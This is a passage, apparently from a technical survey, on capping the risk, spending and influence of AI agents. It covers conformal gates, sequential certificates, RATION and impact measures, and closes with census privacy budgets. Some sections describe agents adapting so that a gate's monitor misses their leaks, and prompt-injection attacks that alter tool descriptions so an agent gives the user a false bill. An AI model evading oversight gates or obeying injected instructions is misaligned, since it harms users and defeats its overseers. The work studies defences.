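Control engineers have long used a similar budget, called a chance constraint. It limits the probability that a system, such as an autonomous vehicle, leaves its safe region at any time during a plan. By the union bound, a planner can satisfy the constraint by giving each time step its own limit, as long as these limits add up to no more than the total.

An even split is wasteful because a vehicle needs much more of the allowance when passing an obstacle than when crossing open space. In 2008, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams published a better method called iterative risk allocation. It starts with an even split and finds the best plan under those limits. It then moves allowance from the steps where the plan stays well within its limit to the steps where the limit forces a detour, and plans again.

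An AI agent's allowance could be divided in a similar way. Suppose 9,900 of its 10,000 actions only read files and the other 100 delete them. If each read has at most a one-in-100-million chance of causing a catastrophe, all the reads together add at most about 0.01% to the total risk. That leaves almost all of the 1% cap for the deletions, which can each have a risk of nearly one in 10,000. About 30,000 trials without a catastrophe would then be enough to test the deletions. Testing the reads to their limit would take 300 million trials, so that limit has to be ensured by the design of the system, such as permissions that make it impossible to change a file.

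Ono and Williams could calculate the risk at each step because they had a mathematical model of the random disturbances acting on the vehicle, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI agent's mistakes.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide a risk budget by source instead of by time. They define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a given period and split it into parts for the system's data, its hardware and its models. Their system estimates the three parts continually from the AI's behaviour and changes how the AI uses each component when an estimate rises. They prove that, under stated assumptions, the system stays within its risk budget.

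Their system estimates expected harm rather than measuring it directly, so it protects people only if the estimates are at least as high as the true values. Banerjee and Raju also acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal how much each component contributes. If a model leaks a private record only because that record was in its data, the harm requires both components, and the split between them depends on the calibration procedure.

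### Harmful steps and harmful episodes

Developers can also set a gate's threshold from past cases, without bounding the risk of each action. Conformal risk control, a general method for doing this, chooses the threshold so that the expected loss in the next case stays below a target. *G-CARB* applies the method to complete runs of an agent, called episodes.

The choice of unit matters because a gate that limits only the share of harmful actions can still allow many harmful episodes, as in the earlier example of 20-action tasks.

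The gate in *G-CARB* gives every proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1. If a score exceeds a threshold, the gate ends the episode before the action runs and hands the task to a person or a sandbox. A ledger records whether any of five harms occurred before that point: a private data leak, a harmful payment, an irreversible action, a harmful message or a security breach. The episode's loss is 1 if any of them occurred, even if the agent later repaired the damage, and 0 otherwise.

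Calibration uses n past episodes recorded without a gate:

1. For each possible threshold, replay every episode up to the point where the gate would have stopped it.
2. Count the episodes in which harm occurred before that point.
3. Add 1 to the count and divide by n + 1.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which the result is within the budget.

With 492 past episodes and a budget of 5%, the chosen threshold can allow harm in at most 23 of those episodes, since 24/493 is just below 5%.

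The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that the next episode could equally well have appeared anywhere among the past ones. The proof uses the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 episodes is within the budget. The calibration rule can't choose a higher threshold, because the added 1 counts the next episode as harmful. A lower threshold only stops episodes sooner, so it can't increase the loss. The next episode is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most that average. Actions within an episode can depend on one another in any way.

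The experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do ordinary tasks while some tool outputs contain malicious instructions. Two open models with 14 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, were tested on 984 episodes per model. The results are averages over 200 random splits into equal calibration and test sets. The episode-based gate in the table scores each action using a random selection of earlier records. The main method had the same rates of harm at the 5% budget.

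| Model | Budget | Harmful episodes, no gate | Harmful steps, step-based gate | Harmful episodes, step-based gate | Harmful episodes, episode-based gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 13.3% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 13.3% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 22.5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 22.5% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 8.5% |

The step-based gate met its own target every time but prevented no harm in three of the four cases. The episode-based gate met the target that matters, but it greatly reduced the agent's useful work. With Qwen2.5 and a 5% budget, it stopped about half of all episodes, and the agent completed 16.8% of its tasks without help, compared with 43.6% with no gate. With Qwen3 at the same budget, it stopped about 99% of episodes, so most of the remaining harm must have happened in episodes that it stopped too late.

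The main method scores only relevant records, to avoid unnecessary stops. It builds a graph that links an earlier record to a later action when they share an identifier or an exact piece of text, then follows the links from private data to the proposed action. With Qwen2.5 at 5%, this raised the share of completed tasks by about 10 percentage points over scoring the whole history. But scoring a random selection of records of the same size did about as well. The scoring rule adds points for any private or malicious record in its input, related or not, so removing records at random also lowers the score.

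The graph did help in artificial test cases that separated related from unrelated records. In a set with 80 leaks and 240 harmless episodes, it stopped every leak and no harmless episodes. Scoring the whole history stopped a third of the harmless episodes, and random selection stopped two thirds. A gate without the relevant history has to treat cases alike when they differ only in that history. If half of such cases are harmful and the budget is 5%, the gate can let through at most 10% of them, so it must block at least 90% of the harmless ones.

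The 5% limit is an average over both the calibration data and the next episode, so a particular batch of episodes can exceed it. It also covers only the harms that the ledger can detect, and the ledger may miss a leak that the agent paraphrases. Nobody has compared the ledger with human judgments.

Even when the guarantee holds, the budget applies to only one episode. A 5% chance of harm per episode allows an average of 50 harmful episodes in 1,000, so risk still accumulates over a deployment, as it does over the steps of an episode. The rule also can't certify a budget below 1/(n + 1) from n past episodes. To keep the chance of a catastrophe within 1% over 10,000 episodes, a developer would need a budget of one in a million per episode, and therefore at least 999,999 past episodes.

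Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, also calibrate on complete runs, for agents that retrieve documents and call tools. They consider exchangeability often too strong an assumption for real agents, because document collections, tools and users' questions change. They therefore give more weight to past runs that resemble the current one, which reduces the effective sample size. If ten of 1,000 past runs carry nearly all the weight, the threshold is based on about ten runs, and they advise treating it as fragile. With this weighting, the guarantee also depends on an assumption about how quickly risk can change between similar runs.

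### Evidence that developers can check at any time

Developers often watch test results as they arrive and stop when the numbers look good. An ordinary 95% confidence bound is not valid if they do this, because the bound would have to hold at every moment they might stop. A privacy odometer has to meet the same requirement, which is why it gives a looser bound than one for a single fixed moment. An evidence process, a running score that works like a gambler's wealth, solves this problem.

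In the version that Bhardwaj and colleagues use, the aim is to certify that an agent succeeds more often than some rate p₀. The wealth starts at 1. Before each task, the developer chooses the size of a bet, λ, using only earlier results. After the task, she multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(y − p₀),

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. She issues the certificate when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

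Suppose the agent's chance of success on the next task never exceeds p₀, whatever has happened so far. The wealth then doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is because her average wealth is still at most 1 if she stops as soon as it reaches 1/α. That average is at least P/α, where P is the probability of reaching 1/α, so P is at most α. She can therefore check after every task without raising her risk of a false certificate above 5%.

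The size of the bet affects only how long it takes to get a certificate. In tests, the rate of false certificates stayed below 5% for every permitted bet, but the average wait ranged from about 15 to about 404 tasks.

The condition on the next task is stricter than a condition on the overall success rate, as an example from the same paper shows. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides whether the agent succeeds at every task or fails at every task, so its success rate on any given task is 50%. A developer tests whether the rate is above 50%, with λ = 1. If the agent succeeds at every task, each success multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and her wealth reaches about 25.6 after eight tasks. She therefore issues a certificate half of the time, although she had planned for a false-certificate rate of 5%.

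This example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's condition fails once a success makes the next one certain. The lucky agent will keep succeeding, but the certificate is false as a claim about the next copy of the agent, which gets its own coin flip. A hidden malicious instruction that controls only some sessions would have the same effect on a safety test.

The certificate is also weaker evidence about the future than it may seem. High wealth is evidence that the chance of success was above p₀ at some point during the test, but that chance could have declined later. Bhardwaj and colleagues made their certificates permanent because later failures don't change the fact that the wealth once reached its target. In a check of their software, a certificate stayed in force through 340 consecutive failures.

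*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a system that keeps collecting evidence after deployment. In its example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of the answers it releases to fail an automatic check, and further training changes the hospital's model every week. The system tracks the evidence for each possible confidence threshold separately. It uses the most permissive threshold with enough evidence to support it, and releases nothing if no threshold has enough.

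With high probability, the share of bad answers stays below 5% plus a margin at every moment. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of released answers, so it is widest at the start. The proof also limits how far the model's reliability can drift while an old certificate remains in use. Because the contract caps only the rate of bad answers, 5,000 of 100,000 released answers could be bad.

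### Disasters that take several steps

The figure of three million trials applies to a disaster that a single action can cause. Some disasters require an agent to succeed at several difficult steps in order, such as setting up its own servers and then acquiring money. Evaluators can test each step separately by starting the agent from a prepared state. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many failed attempts at these steps show that the agent is unlikely to complete the whole task.

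The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose a task has k steps, the agent gets B attempts in total, and p₁, …, pₖ are the chances of success at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row, and there are only B − k + 1 places where such a run could begin. By the union bound, the chance of completing the task is at most

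(B − k + 1) · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ.

If the agent keeps all its progress, the successes can occur on any k of the B attempts. The first factor is then the number of ways to choose those k attempts, which is far larger.

The table applies their formulas to 10,000 attempts, with a 1% limit on the chance of completing the task and 95% confidence. It gives the total number of tests to run, spread evenly over the steps. The agent must fail all of them.

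| Task | What a failed attempt erases | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Nothing | 3.0 million |
| Four steps | All progress | 96 |
| Four steps, with a checkpoint after the second | Progress since the last checkpoint | 796 |
| Four steps | Nothing | About 43,000 |

A clean record of 96 tests can thus support the same 1% limit as three million tests of a one-step disaster. Fewer tests are needed because four small probabilities are multiplied, so the result depends on each staying small after every possible history, including the agent's memory of earlier attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how multiplying can otherwise underestimate the risk. If a hidden factor makes the agent succeed at every step in 1% of campaigns and fail at every step in the rest, each step tested from a fresh start has a 1% success rate. Two steps in a row also succeed 1% of the time, but multiplying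 predicts one time in 10,000.

The model also assumes that the agent can't skip a step or find another route. The tests start from states that the evaluators prepared, while a deployed agent reaches each step through its own actions and may have learned something useful on the way. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the measured limits carry over to deployment.

### When the agent adapts to the gate

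The statistical methods above use past behaviour to predict future behaviour. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines when this works for an organisation that wants to add a stricter gate to an agent it already runs. The organisation can use records of earlier episodes to work out what the new gate would have done, as long as everything else stays the same and the agent doesn't anticipate the change. If the gate ends an episode at the first risky action, the record up to that point is still accurate.

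The record also has to include when each harm occurred. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the gate would have stopped the episode before or after the harm. In one experiment, leaving out the timing raised the highest level of harm consistent with the records by up to 2.5 times.

Many gates refuse an action and let the agent try again. Records from the old system don't show what the agent does after a refusal, because that system never refused anything. In tests with agents that ran commands on an isolated computer, a log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide whether either of two such gates was acceptable. Zhao and colleagues settled both cases by restoring saved states and rerunning only the episodes that the gate would have interrupted. This took about half the agent calls of a full live test. But when the agent's instructions announced the gate, predictions from the old records did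 not match the live results.

*G-CARB* has the same restriction. Its replayed episodes match live ones only if the gate does nothing until it ends the episode. A gate that warns the agent or lets it retry can change what the agent does next, so the developers would need to record new episodes with that gate in place.

A silent gate doesn't solve the problem for long if the agent learns from one episode to the next. Suppose an agent finds that its tasks end early when it copies private text into an email, but not when it rewrites the text first. Its later leaks get low scores and no longer resemble the episodes used for calibration. *G-CARB* demonstrates this failure on an artificial test set where half the episodes were leaks. The gate stopped every leak when it had either the exact text or a record of where the data came from. With neither, the threshold that had kept losses at zero stopped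 no leaks, so it allowed as much harm as having no gate.

Recalibrating on recent episodes restores the guarantee only if the agent then stops changing. Opoku and Banahene's weighting doesn't help much, because an agent that makes a harmful run look ordinary also causes the weighting to favor ordinary, harmless runs. Khosravi and Huo's method handles a changing model better because it keeps collecting evidence from the live system. But it depends on an automatic check that the agent can't fool, and it can respond only after some failures have occurred, which may be acceptable for a budget of bad answers but is too late to prevent a single catastrophe.

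The harm ledger's proof covers an agent that knows everything about the gate, because the proof requires charges to be high enough after every history. Estimates from past episodes can't meet that requirement when the agent has a reason to behave differently. A limit built into a tool can meet it. For example, the payment tool refuses transfers above $100 however the agent words its request and whatever it has learned about the gate.

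## Budgets for resources and for influence

A payment tool can enforce a spending limit without estimating any risk, because every transfer has a known amount. Tokens, messages and write operations are just as easy to count. Their totals are exact sums, so capping them requires a complete count and a check before each action, but no probability theory. Influence is much harder to cap because it has no agreed unit.

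### Reserving before spending

Even simple spending caps can fail in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overspending, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects. One user of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code spent $235 in four days, and a user of another tool reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. The most common cause was agents repeatedly retrying a failed step. Khan looked for projects with signs of overspending, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

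Some operators limited the number of calls to a model instead of their cost. In Khan's tests with a cap of about half a cent, spending under such limits reached up to 1,395% of the cap, because some models write much longer answers than others. Other tools track the cost but check it only after each call returns, which is too late to stop the call that exceeds the cap. Agents that run in parallel can also overspend by reading the same balance before any of them has recorded its charge. When Khan reproduced this fault, all 30 runs exceeded the cap, but none did with a lock on the shared counter.

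A better method is to reserve money first and settle afterwards:

1. Before a call, work out the most it could cost.
2. If that amount exceeds the balance, refuse the call. Otherwise, subtract it from the balance in a single step.
3. Make the call.
4. When the provider reports the actual cost, return the difference to the balance.

The money spent, the money reserved and the balance always add up to the cap. The balance never falls below zero and no call costs more than its reservation, so total spending stays within the cap no matter how many agents run at once.

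Large reservations leave some of the budget unused. Suppose the cap is $10 and each call costs $1 but could cost $5. An agent that makes one call at a time gets six calls, after which the remaining $4 is too little to reserve another. If three agents call at once with the full $10 available, only two can start. Khan's default estimates reserved about six times the actual cost on average. Querying a tokenizer for each call brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds.

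Khan's software is a library for the Rust programming language, whose compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or spends it twice. A four-line Python counter kept single agents within the cap equally well. The compiler's checks help mainly when several agents share a budget and a programmer forgets to lock it.

The guarantee also depends on the provider, which must respect the limit on output length, report its charges truthfully and keep its prices fixed. Khan excludes reasoning models because providers may bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. The maximum used in the calculation can be wrong even though the arithmetic is exact.

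*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same method to other resources, including bytes written and processor time. An agent can start child agents, and every charge counts against the child and all its ancestors. If a parent may send 100 messages and gives each of three children a limit of 50, the four agents together still can't send more than 100. If a crash leaves it unclear whether an action ran, the system charges the full amount reserved for that action unless it has a better measurement. It releases the reservation only if the action certainly never started.

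These caps limit an agent's activity, but a single write operation can delete a customer database. To limit harm, a budget has to account for what each action could do.

### Risk budgets for access

In 2004, JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed how the Defense Department controls access to secrets and proposed a risk budget for people's access. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) describes the plan. The government would decide how many secret documents it would accept losing each year, then share information more widely until risk was "increased to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)".

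Each access would count against the budget according to its risk. The Washington Times (2004) reported JASON's example that showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy. JASON proposed measuring risk in units of the risk of giving an average person with a Secret clearance one day's on-screen access to one document.

Researchers at IBM and the US Department of Defense developed a more detailed design in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007). The paper defines risk as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of that damage. Each user has a personal line of risk credit. The system allows low-risk access without using any credit and refuses access above a hard limit. For anything in between, it deducts the amount by which the risk exceeds the low-risk level.

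Cheng and colleagues state that the organisation's total risk always stays below the sum of the credit lines, but their charging rule doesn't guarantee this because it counts only the risk above a free level. Suppose the free level is 10 units and a user has 100 units of credit. An access with a risk of 12 uses only 2 units of credit, so she can make 50 of them, with a total risk of 600. She can also make any number of accesses with a risk below 10 without using any credit. Deducting the full risk of every access would keep the total within the credit lines, but routine work would then use up the credit.

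In *A New Schema for Security in Dynamic Uncertain Environments*, Agrawal argues that a security system must track risk across the whole organisation as well as for each user and document. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that a malicious user may do damage before any countermeasure takes effect.

### RATION

Du and colleagues think few organisations adopted risk budgets because ordinary permissions worked well enough for people. AI agents act much faster, and the prospect of punishment doesn't deter them. Du and colleagues' system, RATION, therefore gives each task its own limits before the agent starts work.

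A language model turns any restrictions in the user's request into explicit limits. A limit can fix a value (an email's recipient), cap a single action ($200 per transfer), or cap a total (three emails). A separate program checks every tool call and blocks any that would break a limit. If the user had capped restarts, the agent that kept restarting a service could not have kept it offline.

Most requests don't indicate how much activity a task should need, so RATION also uses records of similar tasks carried out without an attack. It blocks tools that aren't on the list for that kind of task. It also sets a threshold at the 95th percentile of the past runs for each of three counts: tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens. About 5% of harmless runs will therefore exceed any given threshold, and up to 15% will exceed at least one.

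These behavioural thresholds are soft limits. When a call would exceed one, RATION holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. The agent can then propose the same call again. A threshold of 10 calls becomes 15 after one intervention and about 577 after ten, so an agent that keeps retrying can make hundreds of calls.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on DTap, a benchmark with 14 kinds of work in which attackers hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The attacks succeeded in 38.7% of runs with no defence and 16.5% with RATION. Under attack, the agent also completed slightly more of its tasks with RATION (69.1%) than with no defence (65.7%). A defence that restricted the agent's tools more tightly cut successful attacks to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks.

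The table shows how the rate of successful attacks fell on DTap's telecom tasks and on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, as Du and colleagues added RATION's controls one at a time.

| Controls in place | DTap (telecom) | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Explicit limits on totals added | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| List of permitted tools added | 6.4% | 5.9% |
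| Behavioural thresholds added | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Most of the protection came from explicit limits on single actions, which don't need a ledger. Explicit totals helped considerably on AgentDyn and much less on DTap. The behavioural thresholds stopped no further attacks on DTap. On AgentDyn they stopped most of the attacks that got past the explicit limits, but reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. The thresholds were based on past runs from the same benchmarks as the test tasks, so they may fit less well in real use.

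Attackers who knew how RATION worked tried to get around it. One attack told the agent to insist whenever RATION asked it to reconsider, but this succeeded only 0.6% of the time. Attacks refined over many attempts succeeded up to 15.7% of the time on the telecom tasks. All the successful ones altered the descriptions of tools, which RATION treats as trustworthy. In one case, the agent correctly looked up a bill of $75.89, then told the user it was $80. RATION's counters could not detect this because the agent had made only the call that the task required. Restoring the original descriptions reduced the success rate to 1.2%.

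### Shares and control

Suppose an AI agent buys 55% of a company's shares in eleven purchases of 5% each, and the company decides every question by majority vote. The purchases look alike in the record and cost about the same. After ten of them, the agent owns exactly half of the company and still can't win a vote alone, but the eleventh gives it control.

If influence means control, the buyer gains none from the first ten purchases and all of it from the eleventh. These increments add up correctly, as they do for harm, but a gate that checks each purchase alone has no basis for refusing the last one. Charging in proportion to the shares would not measure influence either. If three shareholders own 49%, 49% and 2%, any two of them can outvote the third, so the smallest has as much voting power as each of the others.

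A gate can still cap influence by capping the resource behind it. Let I(x) be the influence that comes with a shareholding of x. If owning more shares never reduces influence and the ledger keeps x at or below c, the agent's influence is at most I(c). This works even if influence isn't additive and has no agreed unit. With a cap of 45%, the agent can make nine purchases but never own a majority.

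The designer does need to know where the threshold is. If only half of the other shares vote, the agent can outvote them whenever x is greater than (1 − x)/2, that is, once it owns more than a third of the company. The seventh purchase takes it to 35%, so a cap of 45% is too high. A safe cap has to be based on the lowest plausible turnout.

The count also has to cover every route to the same influence. Two agents with 30% of the shares each can together outvote everyone else while both stay below a cap of 45%. An agent might also borrow shares or persuade other owners to vote with it. A cap on shares works only if the ledger includes these routes or the company's rules block them. For looser kinds of influence, such as influence over public opinion, there may be no known threshold and no single resource to count.

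### Impact measures

AI safety researchers have looked for a more general measure, called an impact measure, which is a number for how much an agent changes the world. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward to discourage side effects they did not think to list.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such measure, relative reachability, in 2018. It compares the current state of the world with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. For each possible state s, let R(x, s) be how easily the agent could get from state x to s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The penalty is the average over all s of

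max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s)).

The agent therefore incurs a penalty for options it has destroyed. Suppose a room holds ten vases that the agent can break but not repair, and R is 1 for every state it can reach. Breaking one vase makes half of the possible states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 2^−k, so the second vase adds 0.25 and the tenth adds less than 0.001, even though the tenth may be worth as much as the first.

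Alex Turner, a researcher who publishes on his website TurnTrout, rejects the assumption that impact is mainly a change in the state of the world. He defines it instead as a change in the ability to achieve goals. His method, attainable utility preservation, gives an action a the penalty

Σ w_u · |Q_u(a) − Q_u(inaction)|,

where the sum covers a range of goals u. Q_u is how well the agent could achieve goal u afterwards if it tried, and w_u is the goal's weight. Gains count as well as losses, so an agent that acquires money or computing power pays a penalty even if it destroys nothing.

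### Turner's impact budget

An early post on TurnTrout turns this penalty into a budget. The unit is the penalty for a small reference action, such as using a machine to make one paperclip. The designer allows N units, and the agent ranks its plans by

u − (sum of penalties) / (N × unit),

where u is how well the plan achieves the agent's own goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Doing nothing has no penalty and so scores at least zero. Any plan with penalties above N units scores below zero, so the agent prefers to do nothing. The penalty therefore works as a cap on each plan.

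An agent that makes a new plan at every step could ignore how much of its budget it has already used. In Turner's example, the agent expects that pressing a button will help with its goal. Each plan involves pressing it at most a few times, but if the agent keeps having bad luck, it may go on making new plans and pressing the button indefinitely. To prevent this, he subtracts past penalties from every plan that involves further action, until the end of a long period such as 100 years.

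Splitting an action into smaller steps doesn't reduce the total penalty. If the agent's ability to achieve some goal rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.8, the changes of 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.3, the same as for a single step from 0.5 to 0.8. If the ability falls along the way but still ends at 0.8, the total is larger. For a fixed set of goals, the sum of the penalties is an upper bound on the net change, much as the sum of the ε values is an upper bound on privacy loss. But no added noise guarantees this bound, and the penalties depend on the agent's own predictions.

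The penalty for the share purchases depends on how many further purchases Q allows for. Suppose one goal is to choose the company's next director, and the agent has enough money for all eleven purchases. If Q allows for three further purchases, the eighth incurs the whole penalty for this goal, because it brings a majority within reach. The agent then incurs the penalty before it has control, when a penalty is most useful. If Q allows for eleven further purchases, control is within reach whether or not the agent makes the next one, so no purchase incurs a penalty for this goal. The agent still incurs a penalty for other goals that it could have achieved with the money.

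### How the baseline changes the count

The baseline determines whether small effects add up. Suppose a lake starts at a level of 100 units and a drought lowers it by 10 over 50 days. An agent pumps out one unit a day for 30 days, then returns one unit a day for the other 20. The lake ends at 80, compared with 90 if the agent had done nothing.

| Baseline | What it compares | Measured impact |
|---|---|---|
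| Starting state | 80 with 100 | 20 |
| Inaction since the start | 80 with 90 | 10 |
| Inaction at each step, all effects added | One unit a day for 50 days | 50 |
| Inaction at each step, effects of one unit or less ignored | Nothing large enough to count | 0 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for the drought as well as for its own pumping. It then has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause, for example by stopping farmers from using the lake.

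A baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start is fairer, and it still adds up the daily pumping. However, this baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own good work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have been destroyed if the agent had done nothing.

Turner avoids this by comparing each action with inaction at that step. Once the vase is safe, putting it back counts as a new effect. But repairs also use up the budget, and 20 of the 50 units for the lake come from refilling it. The budget must also count every small effect. If designers cap only the size of each step, or round small effects down to zero, the agent can drain the lake without any recorded impact.

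Comparing only the next moment would also miss delayed effects, such as the damage from a password left in a log file. Turner's method therefore predicts what would happen up to the end of the plan with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing afterwards.

### Objections to impact measures

Doing nothing is not always safe. A car that stops steering on a motorway will crash, so inaction would be a poor baseline for a driving agent. Designers can instead use a fallback such as pulling over, but they then need to know which fallback is safe in each situation.

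Turner measures the agent's ability to achieve goals as a proxy for people's ability. But an agent that locks everyone else out of a computer system it can still use may hardly change its own abilities while reducing other people's. Designers could include goals that depend on people having access, but they would then need to know something about what people value. Supporters of impact measures reply that this is acceptable as long as the measure is easier to specify than human values as a whole.

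Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has argued that an agent could build a second agent to act for it. If the second agent also restricts the first, the first agent's measured abilities might stay nearly constant while the pair becomes much more powerful. Turner proves that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal. Actions that change the first ability therefore always incur some penalty, though it could be very small.

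Turner has since rejected the post's premise that a reward function describes the agent's goals, calling it a misconception about how training works. Training an agent with an impact penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that it will try to stay within the budget. A gate outside the agent could calculate the penalty and block actions, but it would need its own accurate predictions of what the agent could achieve.

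### Limits on one participant's influence

Differential privacy provides a unit for measuring one kind of influence. In 2007, Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar applied it to collective decisions such as auctions. The data set holds each participant's bid or vote, and the output is the decision. If the procedure is ε-differentially private, changing one participant's submission changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. If no outcome has a negative value for a participant, lying about her preferences can multiply her expected benefit by at most e^ε.

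Their exponential mechanism gives every possible outcome a score and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to

exp(ε × score / (2Δ)),

where Δ is the most that one participant can change any score. For a vote between two projects, the score can be the number of votes, so Δ is 1. If one project leads by m votes, its odds of winning are e^(εm/2) to 1. A voter who switches sides changes the lead by 2 and the odds by a factor of e^ε. No single vote can decide the result, so this procedure has no equivalent of the eleventh share purchase.

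The loss of accuracy depends on the number of voters. At ε = 0.1, a project that leads by 92 votes wins 99% of the time. Among 10,000 voters, that is a lead of less than one percentage point. But a committee of ten that votes unanimously would get its choice only about 62% of the time.

The composition theorems apply to one participant's influence on a procedure's decisions, because the procedure's own randomness bounds that influence. The total privacy loss therefore also limits the participant's influence over a long series of decisions. Impact measures have no comparable guarantee, because they depend on predictions of what an agent could do.

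The method suits only decisions that many participants share. If a company asks one agent to write its software, a procedure with a small ε would have to produce almost the same software whatever the agent wrote.

The limit also applies to each participant separately. At ε = 0.1, an agent that controls 100 voting accounts can change the odds by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. An agent with a single account can have the same effect if it persuades 100 other voters to switch sides. An institution can limit the number of accounts by checking identities, but it has no similar way to count the votes an agent has changed by persuasion.

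## Setting, refilling and exhausting a budget

The composition theorems assume that someone has already chosen the budget's unit, size and period, and they don't determine what should happen when the budget runs out. Organisations that use differential privacy have had to make these choices themselves. A poor choice can make a cap nearly meaningless even when the ledger's arithmetic is correct. For example, a limit on each voting account fails when one agent controls 100 accounts.

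### The size of the 2020 census budget

US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish data that identify individuals. The Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021) describes how it tested its protections in 2018 by attacking its own tables from the 2010 census. Analysts used the tables to reconstruct the block (the smallest census area), sex, age, race and ethnicity of all 309 million people. All five details were right for 46% of the population. The analysts then linked the reconstructed records to commercial databases and correctly identified about 52 million people.

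Some of those matches would have been possible without the person's own record, because it is easy to guess someone's race when nearly all their neighbours are the same race. But 72% of likely matches proved correct in small blocks, where one person's record matters most, compared with 38% overall. The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census to limit this kind of attack.

The Bureau's handbook compares a privacy budget to a dial and describes setting it as a policy decision. The table shows how the budget changed for the file that states use to redraw voting districts. The figures in the last column do not account for δ.

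| Stage | ε for people | ε for housing | Total ε | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, 2019–2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Test data, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 199,000 |
| Final data, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 330 million |

The Census Bureau chose the April budget after more than 600 experimental runs, according to its *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). In June, the Bureau (2021) raised the total budget again after data users asked for more accurate figures on towns, tribal areas, race and ethnicity. It turned down requests for nearly perfect accuracy in individual blocks.

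Under the final bound, an observer who thought a fact about a person had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could become more than 99% certain of it. Küchler, Viand and colleagues (2025) argue in *DPolicy* that the guarantee no longer meaningfully limits a worst-case attacker once ε reaches 7. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an outside review by the National Academies, says the protection actually achieved at such high values is "harder to know".

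The total of 19.61 also covers only one file. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues, 2023) reports a ρ of about 7.70 for a later file's household tables and 4.96 for its tables about people. A third file, on detailed ethnic groups, has a ρ of 9.888, according to the Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* (2024). The Bureau measures overall protection by combining the ρ values of its releases. These three values add up to about 22.5, which Bun and Steinke's formula converts to an ε of about 68 at a δ of one in ten billion.

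Even with a total this large, some details are better protected than others. In the tables about people, only about 0.2% of the budget went to figures for single blocks. Suppose an observer knows everything about a woman except which of several blocks in the same small group she lives in. Only the block figures depend on her block, and their combined ρ of 0.011 limits what these tables reveal about it to an ε of about 1. The limit for the tables as a whole is an ε of about 26.

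For the later file, the Bureau mostly started from accuracy targets. According to Cumings-Menon and colleagues, it collected these targets from data users and then looked for the smallest budget that met them, partly because most of the feedback was about accuracy rather than confidentiality. Researchers more often fix the privacy loss first and then make the data as accurate as that limit allows.

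An AI developer could set a harm budget the Bureau's way, by measuring how much harm an agent has to cause to finish its work and using that as the cap. Such a cap would stop unusual activity, but the harm it allows might still be intolerable. To prevent that, someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable before seeing how much the agent needs, and then drop the tasks that would exceed that limit.

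The Bureau also published some figures exactly, including each state's population and the location of every occupied nursing home. Cumings-Menon and colleagues note that an attacker who knows a person's block can therefore tell that the person doesn't live in a nursing home if the block has none. Likewise, if a gate exempts some kinds of AI action from its ledger, the cap doesn't limit the harm they do.

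### The ban of 2026

Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy, but the case was dropped, and states drew their voting maps from the noisy data. The National Academies supported the aim of the new system but found that it had substantially delayed the data, reduced the amount published and made some of the data less accurate.

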